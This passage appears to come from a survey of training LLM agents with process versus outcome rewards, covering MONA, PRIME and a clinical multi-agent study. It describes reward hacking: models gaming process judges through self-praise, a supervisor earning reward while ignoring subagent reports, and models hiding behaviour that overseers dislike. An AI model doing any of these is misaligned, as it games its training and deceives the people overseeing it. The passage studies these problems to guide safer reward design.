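Unlike MONA, the method checks a fixed rule instead of asking an overseer to forecast, and it credits each note with the agent's next verdict. However, when the log cannot arrive, the trained agents reject work that is usually right, so someone who wanted only the most accurate verdicts would prefer the untrained pair. The training makes sense if an unchecked approval is unacceptable even when the work is right, as it might be in an audit.

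### When process rewards mislead or only get in the way

A judge may reward a process that only looks good. The coach's higher scores for one type of task and the self-praise of the Qwen team's model both suggest this. MONA doesn't remove the risk, because an agent can still gain by making a single step look useful to the overseer. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that badly specified process rewards are easier to exploit than outcome rewards.

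A program that checks the process avoids flattery but may check too little. In the clinical study, a supervisor could earn the full hybrid reward by calling exactly the right subagents, ignoring their reports and guessing the classification correctly. This may have happened to some extent, because much better evidence barely changed classification accuracy. One could test this by altering the subagents' reports and seeing whether the supervisor's answer changes. The check also relied on expert records of the evidence for 931 training cases, and few tasks have such records.

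Rewarding a model based on its visible reasoning may also teach it to hide behavior the overseer dislikes rather than stop it.

Rules about process can only narrow the search when any method is acceptable. If nobody cares how the Data Engineer fills in missing values, for example, favoring one technique can only exclude others that might lead to better predictions. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists. They give the example of computer chip design, where measurements of power use and area can guide training directly, while feedback on each step would require detailed expert knowledge.

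A process reward can still help agents learn even when only the answer matters. *PRIME* (2026) trained models on problems with checkable answers, using a reward that required consistent reasoning as well as a right answer. Average accuracy rose from 37.1% to 41.7% for a model with 8 billion parameters and from 43.2% to 47.1% for one with 14 billion. According to the paper, accuracy improved because the stricter reward no longer reinforced lucky guesses.

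Developers can sometimes avoid the choice by asking for the evidence as part of the result. Lee and colleagues also trained single agents that had to list their evidence in the final answer, so a program could score the list and the classification together. Compared with the outcome-only reward, the hybrid reward slightly raised the share of cases these agents classified correctly, to 78–80%, and raised their evidence F1 from 0.16–0.30 to 0.56–0.58. But this works only for conduct that leaves a trace in the result, and an agent can overwrite another agent's files without leaving one.
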